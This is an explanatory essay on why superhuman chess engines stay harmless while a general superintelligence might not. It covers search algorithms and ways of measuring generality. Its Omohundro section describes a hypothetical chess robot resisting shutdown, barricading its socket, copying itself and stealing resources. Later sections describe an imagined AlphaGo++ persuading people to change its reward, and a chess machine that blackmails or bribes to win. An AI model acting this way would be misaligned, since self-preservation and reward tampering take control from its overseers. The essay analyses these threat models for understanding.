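# Chess engines, general intelligence and the threat from superintelligent AI

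## The puzzle: superhuman at chess, harmless everywhere else

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and engines have kept improving since. No human can now compete with the best of them, yet they threaten nobody. People run them on phones, use them to prepare for tournaments and close them when they have finished.

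Many researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine that would far outperform people at nearly every kind of thinking, could end human dominance on Earth. Some think it could kill everyone. This is strange to believe after what happened with chess. Many people regarded the game as a summit of human intellect, yet nothing terrible followed when machines overtook humans at it. Why should the outcome be different when machines overtake humans at other kinds of thinking?

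The usual answer is that a chess engine is narrow and a superintelligence would be general. That may well be right, but "narrow" and "general" need definitions, and the answer relies on an unstated argument with several steps, most of which somebody disputes.

### How far ahead the engines are

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the expected score between them, where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

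E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal players have d = 0, so each expects half a point per game. At a gap of 800 points, the exponent is −800/400 = −2, so E = 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over a hundred games the stronger player should score about 99 points, for instance by winning 98 and drawing two. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the players' expected scores by ten, so the ratio is 10 to 1 at a gap of 400 and 100 to 1 at a gap of 800.

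The real gap is close to that worked case. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* gives the engine Stockfish a rating of 3545 and Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, 2839. The difference of 706 points yields an expected score of about 0.98 for Stockfish. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, puts today's engines at around 3600, which would leave Carlsen a little over one point in a hundred games. (These figures are rough. Engines mostly earn their ratings against other engines and humans earn theirs against other humans, so the two lists do not line up exactly.)

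An Elo rating measures how well a player does at one particular game. Nobody could predict from Stockfish's chess rating of 3545 how well it would do at checkers, which it cannot play at all.

### Narrow, general, superintelligent

A narrow system is an AI system that works in one domain or on a small fixed set of tasks, however well it performs there. "Narrow" does not mean "weak", though people often hear it that way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) wrote in *Superintelligence* that a conventional chess engine "plays chess; it can do no other", and this is true even of an engine that beats every human alive. One practical sign of narrowness, according to the website Keep the Future Human, is that developers have to retrain the system before it can take on a new task. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that a self-driving car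 cannot submit a legal move when someone holds a chessboard up to its camera, and that the best chess program cannot find its way to city hall.

Narrow superhuman performance is old and common. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Bostrom noted that bats interpret sonar signals better than people do, calculators outdo people at arithmetic, and chess programs beat them at chess. He expected software to surpass people at more and more tasks. But he thought the deeper issues arise only with machines that have "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board".

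General intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, including unfamiliar ones. An environment here is whatever a system acts on and observes, such as a chessboard, a computer or the physical world. Bostrom describes general intelligence as including common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains.

General intelligence comes in degrees. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, almost anything that uses information to pursue a goal will succeed in some environments, and no finite being succeeds in all of them. Humans, for example, do badly in the deep sea and worse in interstellar space. AlphaZero, a later system from Google, reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, so it is less narrow than Deep Blue but still much narrower than a ten-year-old. It is harder to say whether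 anyone can put a number on such comparisons.

In the same 2014 book, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect far beyond "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess engine doesn't meet this definition because it far exceeds human performance in only one domain. The definition leaves open how a superintelligence works internally and whether it is conscious.

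Some writers use "superintelligence" more loosely. Bostrom himself allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, and *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) counts Deep Blue and AlphaZero among them. In this sense, superintelligences have existed since the 1990s and have done no harm, which is the same puzzle. Without the qualifier "domain-specific", the word means the broad kind.

### How chess lost its standing as a test

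The distinction between narrow and general AI looks obvious now, but it didn't to the founders of the field, at least where chess was concerned. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the earliest AI programs, thought that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Bostrom, who quotes the line, thinks this expectation was perhaps not unreasonable at the time. Playing great chess seemed to require learning abstract concepts, planning flexibly, making ingenious deductions and maybe even modelling the opponent's thoughts. A machine with those abilities would have been useful for many things besides chess.

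Two decades later, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter turned the same idea into a prediction. He wrote that any programs able to beat anyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence" rather than just chess programs, and would be as temperamental as people. One of them might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis revisited this prediction in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, after Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov, which Kasparov won 4–2 in February 1996. Davis judged that events had already thoroughly disproved Hofstadter, since a program built on the narrowest principles could beat almost anyone and would soon beat everyone. Deep Blue had no concept of poetry. It could not even answer elementary questions about chess, such as what checkmate is, or whether a bishop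 now on a black square will ever stand on a white one, but it could produce "a next move of extraordinary quality".

Between the matches, IBM's team improved the machine's endgame databases and its method of scoring positions, and hired more grandmasters as advisers. The machine that played the rematch, in New York in May 1997, evaluated 200 million positions per second. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, the next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the sixth, for a final score of 3.5–2.5. Deep Blue was the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament time controls. Many people saw the rematch as a symbolic test of whether computers were catching up with human intelligence, and Kasparov said afterwards that he had seen "something similar to an artificial intellect".

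IBM then retired Deep Blue, which went to the Smithsonian in Washington. According to IBM, its architecture was later widely used in financial modelling, and related techniques helped with drug development. Deep Blue could not apply itself to a new problem such as managing a stock portfolio. Engineers saw that a method for searching huge numbers of possibilities might suit other problems, and they built new systems to use it.

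There are two explanations for why chess lost its standing as a test of intelligence. One is that people moved the goalposts. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", and Bostrom has some sympathy with the complaint. The other is that people learned that chess takes much less general intelligence than they had supposed. Bostrom accepts this too, and it seems the more important of the two. Somebody who began to dismiss chess only after 1997 might be moving the goalposts. Hofstadter is a different case, because he had described eighteen years earlier what a winning program would be like, and the program that won was nothing like his description.

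A machine's outstanding skill at a task that humans solve by thinking hard is poor evidence that it can do anything else. A person who plays grandmaster chess can also hold a conversation, learn to drive and run a household, because one brain does all of these things. People naturally but mistakenly assumed that a machine would need the same abilities to play chess that well.

That result reassures people about chess engines. It is less reassuring about AI as a whole, because it also showed how badly experts can misjudge the difficulty of a mental task. If a surprisingly simple algorithm was enough for expert chess, Bostrom notes, it is tempting to speculate that one might be enough for general reasoning too. (He offers this as a speculation, and one solved game is thin support for it.)

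Davis thought that Hofstadter had been right about something deeper. In his view, Kasparov won in 1996 by stepping outside the game, seeing where the machine was weak and steering towards those weaknesses. A year later this was no longer enough, and Deep Blue won. Davis had allowed for that possibility, and held that a reasoner with this power of abstraction would still have creative and adaptive capacities "immeasurably beyond" those of a reasoner without it. Deep Blue's victory does not count against this claim, because the claim is about abilities away from the board.

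### The argument in premises

Davis's thought is close to the centre of the standard answer. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Humans dominate other species through their general cognitive ability.
2. Chess engines lack that ability.
3. A system with much more of it than humans have could take over the dominant position.
4. So breadth of ability, and not skill at any one task, marks the dangerous system.

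In *Superintelligence*, a short essay published five years before the book of the same title, Bostrom (2009) argued that humanity owes its dominant position to its ingenious brains, not to strong muscles or sharp teeth. Brains made complex social organisation possible and allowed people to accumulate technical and scientific knowledge. In the 2014 book, Bostrom also argues that fairly minor changes in brain size and neural organisation separated humans from their last common ancestor with the great apes, and that these changes led to a great leap in cognitive ability. If small differences in brains had such large effects, a larger difference might matter a great deal.

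In the book, Bostrom compares humans to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He argues that the fate of humankind would similarly depend on what a superintelligence did. The 2009 essay gives some reasons to think that machines could get that far ahead. An artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, and people can easily copy a machine intellect, so that each copy starts with everything its predecessors knew. Bostrom left open whether the outcome would be good or bad. Premise 3 is therefore a claim about what such a system could do, and someone can accept it without expecting disaster.

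Of the four statements, the one about engines is the safest. The conclusion is much less certain, even if the statements before it are true. A chess engine differs from the human species in many ways besides breadth. It acts only on a board, answers one query at a time, and has little of what AI researchers call agency, the capacity to pursue goals over many steps by choosing actions. Any of these differences might explain why engines are harmless, and the argument gives no reason for picking breadth over the others. The claim about human dominance is similarly loose, because it concerns billions of people who share tools, institutions and a written record, and a person alone in a forest dominates very little despite having the same general intelligence.

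Breadth isn't sufficient either, since ordinary adults have it without posing this kind of threat. The premises are about systems with *much more* general ability than humans have, and the conclusion makes sense only with the same condition. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the people most worried about AI, also emphasize this condition. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to their book, calls Deep Blue "clearly quite narrow" but says that whether ChatGPT is generally intelligent depends on what one means by the question. They consider superintelligence the more important distinction.

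Kasparov does not accept the argument. In a 2026 interview that Friedel excerpts, he said that machines amplify both good and bad, and that the danger comes from the humans who use them. In a part of the interview that appears in Skai.gr's Greek translation (2026), he added that those who prophesy superintelligence cannot say what intelligence is. *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI* (Kasparov, 2026), an essay published that September, grants that AI carries serious risks but calls predictions of the end of the world "light on specifics". Demis Hassabis, a very strong player who leads Google's AI research and created AlphaZero, also has long experience of chess machines, but he worries about AI going rogue. He explains why in a video that ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) presents.

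## What confines a chess engine to the board

A chess engine stays on the board because of how its programmers built it, as following one through a single move shows. Stockfish is a convenient example because it is free and anyone can read its code.

### One move, step by step

A chess app sends Stockfish the current position as a line of text that gives the pieces row by row, whose turn it is, who may still castle and a few other details. Stockfish converts this text into a small set of 64-bit numbers, with one bit for each square. Nearly every modern engine reports its analysis through the same protocol, the Universal Chess Interface, according to *Matilda* (2026).

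The program then lists the legal moves. There are 20 in the starting position and often 30 or more in the middle of a game. They make up the engine's action space, the set of all actions open to it. Programmers wrote the rules of chess into the code that generates the list, so Stockfish cannot play an illegal move or do anything else that isn't on the list. Language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, have no such list. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker found that all the models they tested proposed illegal moves much more often as the positions became less familiar.

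The engine then chooses a move. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes a design that goes back to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function gives each position a number. Engines usually express the number in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value. Here a positive score favours White.

The rule for combining these numbers is minimax. It assumes that White will choose the move with the highest score and Black the move with the lowest. If V(s) is the value of position s, then:

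- V(s) = the evaluation function's score for s, if the search stops there
- V(s) = the largest value among the positions that White can move to, if it is White's turn
- V(s) = the smallest value among the positions that Black can move to, if it is Black's turn

Suppose White has three legal moves, Black has three replies to each, and the search stops after Black's reply. The positions at the end of the search are called leaves.

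| White's move | Score after reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Value to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a knight | +30 | +50 | +40 | +30 |
| Take a pawn with the queen | −800 | skipped | skipped | −800 or lower |
| Castle | +60 | +45 | +70 | +45 |

The program starts with the knight move, which scores +30 for White after Black's best reply. Then it tries the pawn capture. Black's first reply takes the queen, and the score falls to −800. A search that stopped after White's own move would miss this and rate the capture highly, because White is a pawn up. The program skips Black's other two replies because Black can already hold White to −800, so the capture can't be better than the knight move. Castling scores +45, and the program plays it.

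Skipping branches in this way is called alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score that White can already count on and beta is the corresponding limit for Black. Pruning never changes the value that minimax gives to the starting position; it only saves work. How much it saves depends on the order of the moves. In the example the program scored seven leaves out of nine. Had it looked at castling first, and at the reply that scores +30 first among the replies to the knight move, it would have scored only five. In general, with b legal moves in every position and a search d moves deep (counting each player's moves separately), plain minimax scores b^d leaves. If d is even and the best moves always come first, alpha-beta scores only

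2 × b^(d/2) − 1

With 30 legal moves and a depth of eight, that is about 1.6 million leaves instead of 656 billion.

No program can determine in advance the best order in which to search moves, so much of the work of building an engine goes into guessing it. Stockfish searches to a shallow depth, uses the results to reorder the moves, and searches again more deeply, repeating this until its time runs out. It also stores positions it has already analysed, because different sequences of moves often lead to the same position. When few pieces remain, it can look up the result in an endgame database.

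A small neural network scores the leaves of the search tree. Its inputs record which pieces stand on which squares, and a single move changes only a few of them. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) explains that the program therefore updates its previous calculation instead of starting again, which lets it score millions of positions during a search. Stockfish 12, in September 2020, was the first official release to work this way. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) puts the gain over Stockfish 11 at roughly 130 Elo points in games between engines, enough to win about 68% of the available points against the older version.

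Finally, Stockfish sends back its chosen move as a few characters of text.

*PAWN* (2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3692 and the original Stockfish an estimated 2747. At those ratings, the original would score on average less than half a point in a hundred games against Stockfish 18. Other sources rate the best engines somewhat lower, but rating lists differ in hardware, time limits and opponents. The 945-point improvement came entirely from better search and better scoring of positions. Stockfish still takes a position as input and outputs a move.

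### AlphaZero's route

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built AlphaZero differently. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess, but no opening theory and no values for the pieces. For any position, its one large neural network gives each legal move a probability, which serves as a first guess at how good the move is, and rates the position between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).

AlphaZero uses these outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search. Plaat recalls how strange the method seemed to researchers who had grown up with minimax, where one tries every move in case an attack hides behind a harmless-looking one. Monte Carlo tree search deliberately leaves moves out, and in Go it worked much better. AlphaZero's version runs many simulations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest total of

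Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after this move, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and a position has two legal moves after 16 simulations. One move has a probability of 0.6, 14 tries and an average value of 0.20, so its total is 0.20 + 0.6 × 4/15 = 0.36. The other has a probability of 0.4, two tries and an average value of 0.10, so its total is 0.10 + 0.4 × 4/3 = 0.63. The program tries the second move next, even though it looks worse so far, because two tries give little evidence of its value.

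When a simulation reaches a new position, the network scores it, and the program adds the score to the averages of all the moves that led there. After a set number of simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, explained in a 2018 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Stuart Russell*, that once you are sure a move is terrible, thinking more about it is a waste because you won't change your mind. But a move that looks slightly worse than a guaranteed draw may deserve more thought if it could still turn out to win.

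The network learns by playing against itself. It starts with random settings, so its first games are nonsense. For each position in a game, the program stores how often the search tried each move and who won the game. Training then adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its values closer to the actual results. Search usually finds better moves than the network's first guesses, so the network improves by imitating it. The improved network then makes the next round of searches better.

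AlphaZero first played Stockfish in late 2017, winning 28 games out of 100, drawing 72 and losing none. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published a fuller account in *Science* in 2018, reporting a 1,000-game match in which AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. This is a clear but modest lead of about 50 Elo points. AlphaZero had trained at chess for about nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, and had overtaken Stockfish after four. It examined only about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, but its network made up for the slower search.

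The Stockfish that lost these matches still used a hand-written scoring function. Its developers later combined a learned scoring function with their fast alpha-beta search, and *PAWN* reports that Stockfish was again the strongest engine in 2020. Both designs remain in use. Volunteers built the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero on AlphaZero's method.

Training with the same method took about 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. "AlphaZero" refers both to this learning method, which was general enough for three games, and to the three players it produced. Each player had its own network, trained from scratch on one game with rules that engineers supplied. Like Stockfish, the chess player could not play Go. The method was less narrow than Deep Blue, but each trained player was as narrow as Deep Blue.

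Researchers may also have learned less about general intelligence from the method than they had hoped. Russell said in the interview that people once expected a strong Go program to have to work somewhat as humans do, dividing the board into loosely connected parts and then working out how they interact. That would have been useful elsewhere, because everyday life also consists of loosely connected activities. He found AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, "a little bit disappointing" because its design was not very different from Deep Blue's, or even from that of Arthur Samuel's 1950s checkers program.

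### Goals inside the game

Stockfish and AlphaZero choose moves in almost entirely different ways, but they have the same limits. They represent only chess positions, act only by making legal moves, and use only scores that estimate how the game will go. Within those limits they plan extremely well. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, remarks that a chess program "plans very well and cannot remember at all", while a search engine does the opposite.

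An engine's planning includes intermediate goals, which are useful because they help achieve something else, such as protecting the queen or moving pieces to squares where they have more options. Programmers don't need to write a specific rule for protecting the queen. When the engine searches a few moves ahead, positions without the queen usually score badly, so it avoids the moves that lead to them. It will still give up the queen if that leads to checkmate. According to an interview in Communications of the ACM, AlphaZero often sacrifices a lot of material for a long-term advantage, in a way that can shock chess players.

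An essay from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, advises against explaining a chess engine's move with statements such as "It likes moving its queen". It is better to say that the engine chose the move because it leads to a win, though this is also a simplification. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) points out that AlphaGo chooses more or less at random once it calculates that every move loses against perfect play, whereas a person who wanted to win would set a trap and hope for a mistake. Russell therefore prefers to describe AlphaGo as the product of an imperfect training process that rewarded winning.

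Still, engines do, in a sense, pursue intermediate goals. A queen is useful for almost any plan on the chessboard, so engines with very different designs tend to keep theirs. Staying switched on is just as useful for almost any plan in the wider world, so why don't engines protect their power supply as they protect their queens?

A chess engine is confined to the board because its search contains only chess positions, and "somebody switches off the computer" is not one. Stockfish chooses between moves by comparing the positions they lead to. It does not predict whether the computer is more likely to stay on after one move than after another, so the possibility of a shutdown cannot affect its choice. If a user always closes the program after losing three games in a row, the engine's good moves cause the shutdown, but it will keep playing them.

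Engines receive one piece of information about the outside world, the time left on the clock. Stockfish uses it to decide when to stop searching. It doesn't look for ways to get more time, since no legal move adds any.

More computing power would not free a chess engine from the board. Pleiss and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10^43 possible chess positions. A machine that had worked out the correct move in every one of them would play perfectly but still have no information about its own power plug.

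### Omohundro's chess robot

One of the best-known arguments about dangerous AI seems to contradict this. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems of almost any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers take steps to prevent it. His main example was a robot that plays chess. In a March 2008 talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he compared a carelessly designed one to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" and said it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

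Omohundro later summarized the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play while you are off, then you should try to stay on. Suppose, for example, that the robot expects to win 1,000 games over its lifetime, but there is a one in ten chance that its owner will unplug it before the first. If it does nothing, it can expect 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 wins. If it spends the time of five games barricading the socket, and this works, it can expect 995. A robot that chooses whatever leads to the most wins will build the barricade because it needs power to win games, even if it has no survival instinct.

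This is a good argument, but it assumes a lot about the robot. In the talk, Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes actions in the world to accomplish a goal. He also assumes that it can predict the results of those actions, at least to some extent. The robot has to know that it runs on electricity, that its owner might cut the supply, and that furniture can block a socket. It also has to be able to move the furniture. And its goal has to cover games it hasn't started, whereas Stockfish's calculations stop at the end of the current one.

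*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post by a Utrecht University researcher on the blog of the Responsible Intelligent Systems project, argues that a chess program by definition cannot start plotting against its owner, however much computing power it has. Programmers define the program's search space, and its goals have no meaning outside that space. The post concedes that if somebody extends the search space to include actions in the world, we should expect the tactics that Omohundro describes. It gives the example of a military drone that can identify and kill people, and says nobody should be surprised if the drone is taught chess and kills its opponent.

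The blog post says that assuming a machine can act in the world begs the question, but Omohundro's argument seems to be about such machines. The objection works against anyone who fears Stockfish. Omohundro invited the reading that his argument applies to Stockfish by saying that his conclusion covered "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", including all those discussed by speakers at the conference. He also said that such systems would reach the behaviour he predicted through learning and self-improvement. Stockfish has no move that rewrites its own code, so it cannot begin that process. For a machine that does act in the world, the blog post and Omohundro make much the same prediction.

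### The world that contains the board

In *Human Compatible*, Russell explains why board-game programs stay confined to the board while discussing a different kind of misbehaviour called wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal instead of earning the reward. The name comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains until they collapsed. AlphaGo received a reward of +1 for each win during training. Why didn't it learn to tamper with the code that awarded the point?

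Russell says AlphaGo's world consists of a simulated board with 361 places for stones. AlphaGo runs on a computer, but its model of the world doesn't include that computer or the code that decides who has won. It can only place stones, and in its model stones affect only the board. The reward arrives "from outside the universe". Russell doesn't apply this reasoning to the off switch, but it covers the switch too, since that is also outside AlphaGo's universe.

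He adds that the separation is artificial and holds partly because AlphaGo is not very intelligent. He imagines a smarter system, AlphaGo++, that doesn't assume the board is all that exists. It might wonder where its opponent's moves come from and what physics makes its own decisions possible. By experimenting, it could work out how its computer operates and infer that other beings exist. It might then arrange its stones into patterns they could read, and eventually persuade them to change its reward.

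AlphaGo++ is speculative, but it shows that a narrow action space is weak protection on its own. Like AlphaGo, it can only place stones, but it can also predict how those stones will affect the people who see them. Building it would require a new design, because AlphaGo's network outputs only estimates of moves and positions, and further training would only make those estimates more accurate.

Russell agrees with Omohundro about machines that do have such a model. *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper he co-wrote, supports Omohundro's view over the view that a machine will resist shutdown only if somebody programs it to preserve itself. It quotes Russell's version of the point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In the podcast interview, he said flatly that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not let people switch it off.

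Omohundro and Russell are describing different machines. Omohundro's robot models and acts on the world that contains the board. Stockfish and AlphaGo have no such model, and although their moves can have effects outside the game, they don't take those effects into account when choosing a move. A mediocre chess player with a model of the room and an arm to reach the socket would fit Omohundro's argument better than the strongest engine, because the argument doesn't depend on skill at chess.

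Russell and Peter Norvig make the same assumption explicit in their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*. In the fourth edition, they ask what would happen if a chess machine could "reason and act beyond the confines of the chessboard". The machine might blackmail or hypnotise its opponent, bribe the audience to make noise while the opponent is thinking, or take over extra computers. Russell and Norvig regard these actions as ways to achieve the machine's only objective, which is to win, and not as malfunctions.

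Stockfish can't search the real world the way it searches a chess position, because its search needs an exact rule for what each action leads to, a complete list of the available actions, and a full view of the current situation. Chess provides all three, but daily life doesn't. Russell gave some of the same reasons in the interview for thinking that Deep Blue and AlphaGo pose no threat to humanity. He also cited the difference in timescale. A person who decides to do a PhD commits to something like a trillion small muscle movements without planning any of them in detail. Even driving is harder to plan than chess, because a chess player knows what the opponent is trying to do, while a driver who sees a turn signal can't tell whether the other car is about to turn or its driver forgot to switch the signal off.

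Russell still called the board-game programs "a step towards" a threat, because AI advances largely by removing the assumptions that make problems easy. By 2018, he said, researchers were starting to have algorithms that could cope with longer timescales, uncertainty and situations that are only partly visible.

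## How generality is defined, measured and written into law

Chess players have Elo ratings, but AI researchers have no agreed scale for how general a system is, partly because they use "general" in at least three senses. It can mean that a system already performs many tasks, that it learns new tasks quickly, or that it succeeds in many environments.

How much someone can do and how quickly they learn don't always go together. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult can do far more, but the child adapts quickly to new situations, so someone who cares more about learning than performance may pick the child. Researchers disagree about machines in the same way, and each sense of "general" has its own proposed measure.

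### A score over every environment

Legg and Hutter first define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To turn this into a number, they describe everything an agent does as a loop. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2) and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are heavily biased, a player who keeps count can learn to make a better guess, while a program that always guesses "one" will keep winning less than it could. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, puzzle or test fits this format. The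 environment decides what earns a reward, so one agent can face many different goals without anybody rewriting it.

They then consider every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones. The complexity K of an environment is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment's weight is 2^(−K). If a policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, then the score of a policy π is

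Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.

In a hypothetical set of four environments, a specialist earns all the available reward in the most complex one and none in the other three, while a generalist earns half the available reward in each.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
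|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 4 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | | | **0.0625** | **about 0.28** |

The generalist scores four and a half times as high, although it isn't especially good at anything. Part of the gap comes from which environment the specialist mastered. If it had mastered environment A instead of D, it would have scored 0.25, close to the generalist's score.

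Skill at chess adds very little to an agent's score on this measure. Suppose the shortest program for chess, including the opponent, were 1,000 bits long, about as much data as 125 letters of text. Perfect play would then add at most 2^(−1000), or roughly 10^(−301), to the score. Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue as their example of a very specialised agent, and they rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action, takes the most promising action 90% of the time, and acts at random otherwise. That program would be very bad at chess, but it could learn to exploit biased coins, which Deep Blue could not. Legg and Hutter also point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

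Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Many hypotheses likewise fit what an agent has seen so far in an unfamiliar environment, and Legg and Hutter want their score to favour agents that act on the simple ones.

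*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A practical concern is that success in human society adds almost nothing to the score, because society is a very complicated environment, yet it is the environment that matters most to anyone worried about superintelligence. Legg and Hutter's partial answer is that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. A high score is therefore evidence of broad ability, but it doesn't guarantee success in any particular complicated environment.

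Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) write in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the definition into a practical test "is not straightforward". No computer can run the highest-scoring policy, AIXI, either. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, weighs each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

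### The choice of reference machine

A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K depends on the idealised computer that runs the programs, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. In 2007 they considered this a minor issue. Any such computer can simulate any other using a translation program, so changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. If K is in the millions, an extra hundred bits hardly matters.

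It matters a great deal for the weights, though, because each extra bit halves them. A hundred bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, and even a few can reverse a ranking. On a different machine, the same four environments might need programs of 4 bits for A, 5 each for B and C, and 1 for D. The weights would then be 0.0625 for A, 0.03125 each for B and C, and 0.5 for D. The specialist would score 0.5 and the generalist about 0.31, so the specialist would now rank as more intelligent even though neither has changed.

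Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that there is almost no limit to such reversals. (Hutter helped to invent the measure.) They define an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever, and every other first action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever. If this environment gets 99.9% of the total weight, AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, scores at most 0.001, and any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

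Leike and Hutter also proved that any policy a computer can run will score as close to the maximum as you like, given a suitable choice of reference machine. Their example is the policy "do nothing", but the result also applies to a chess engine. They conclude that intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense is "entirely subjective".

A defender of the measure could say that nobody would choose such a perverse machine, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines in their proofs unnatural. This seems a fair reply when the gap in breadth is large. With any ordinary programming language, the table-filling program would probably still beat Deep Blue. But nobody has managed to say in general what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, which turned out to have no solution. Another option is to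 allow only machines that are easy to simulate on a standard machine, but someone has to choose that standard. So the measure gives "succeeding across many environments" a clear meaning and explains why a chess engine does badly, but it can't determine which of two closely matched programs does better.

### Learning quickly

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that testing finished skills is the wrong way to measure intelligence. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The similarly titled *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes his remark that intelligence is a process and skill is its output. Deep Blue was highly skilled at chess, but its engineers and their grandmaster advisers had done most of the learning.

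Chollet's definition takes four things into account:

- scope, the range of tasks that the system can learn
- generalization difficulty, how far those tasks differ from what the system already knows
- priors, the knowledge that was there from the start
- experience, the amount of practice the system needs

Suppose two programs reach an Elo rating of 2000, one after 500 practice games and the other after five million. They are equally skilled, but if they started with the same built-in knowledge, the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense. Stockfish ranks lowest by this measure because it doesn't acquire new skills by playing. The idea is older than AI research. Legg and Hutter quote the psychologist H. Woodrow, who described intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity".

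Chollet also proposed a test, now called ARC-AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions of AGI, explains that the puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorization or brute force. The best entry in a 2025 competition on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, scored 24%.

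The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. A player has to explore, guess what the goal is, learn how the game works and plan a solution. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs the first time it plays a game. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished.

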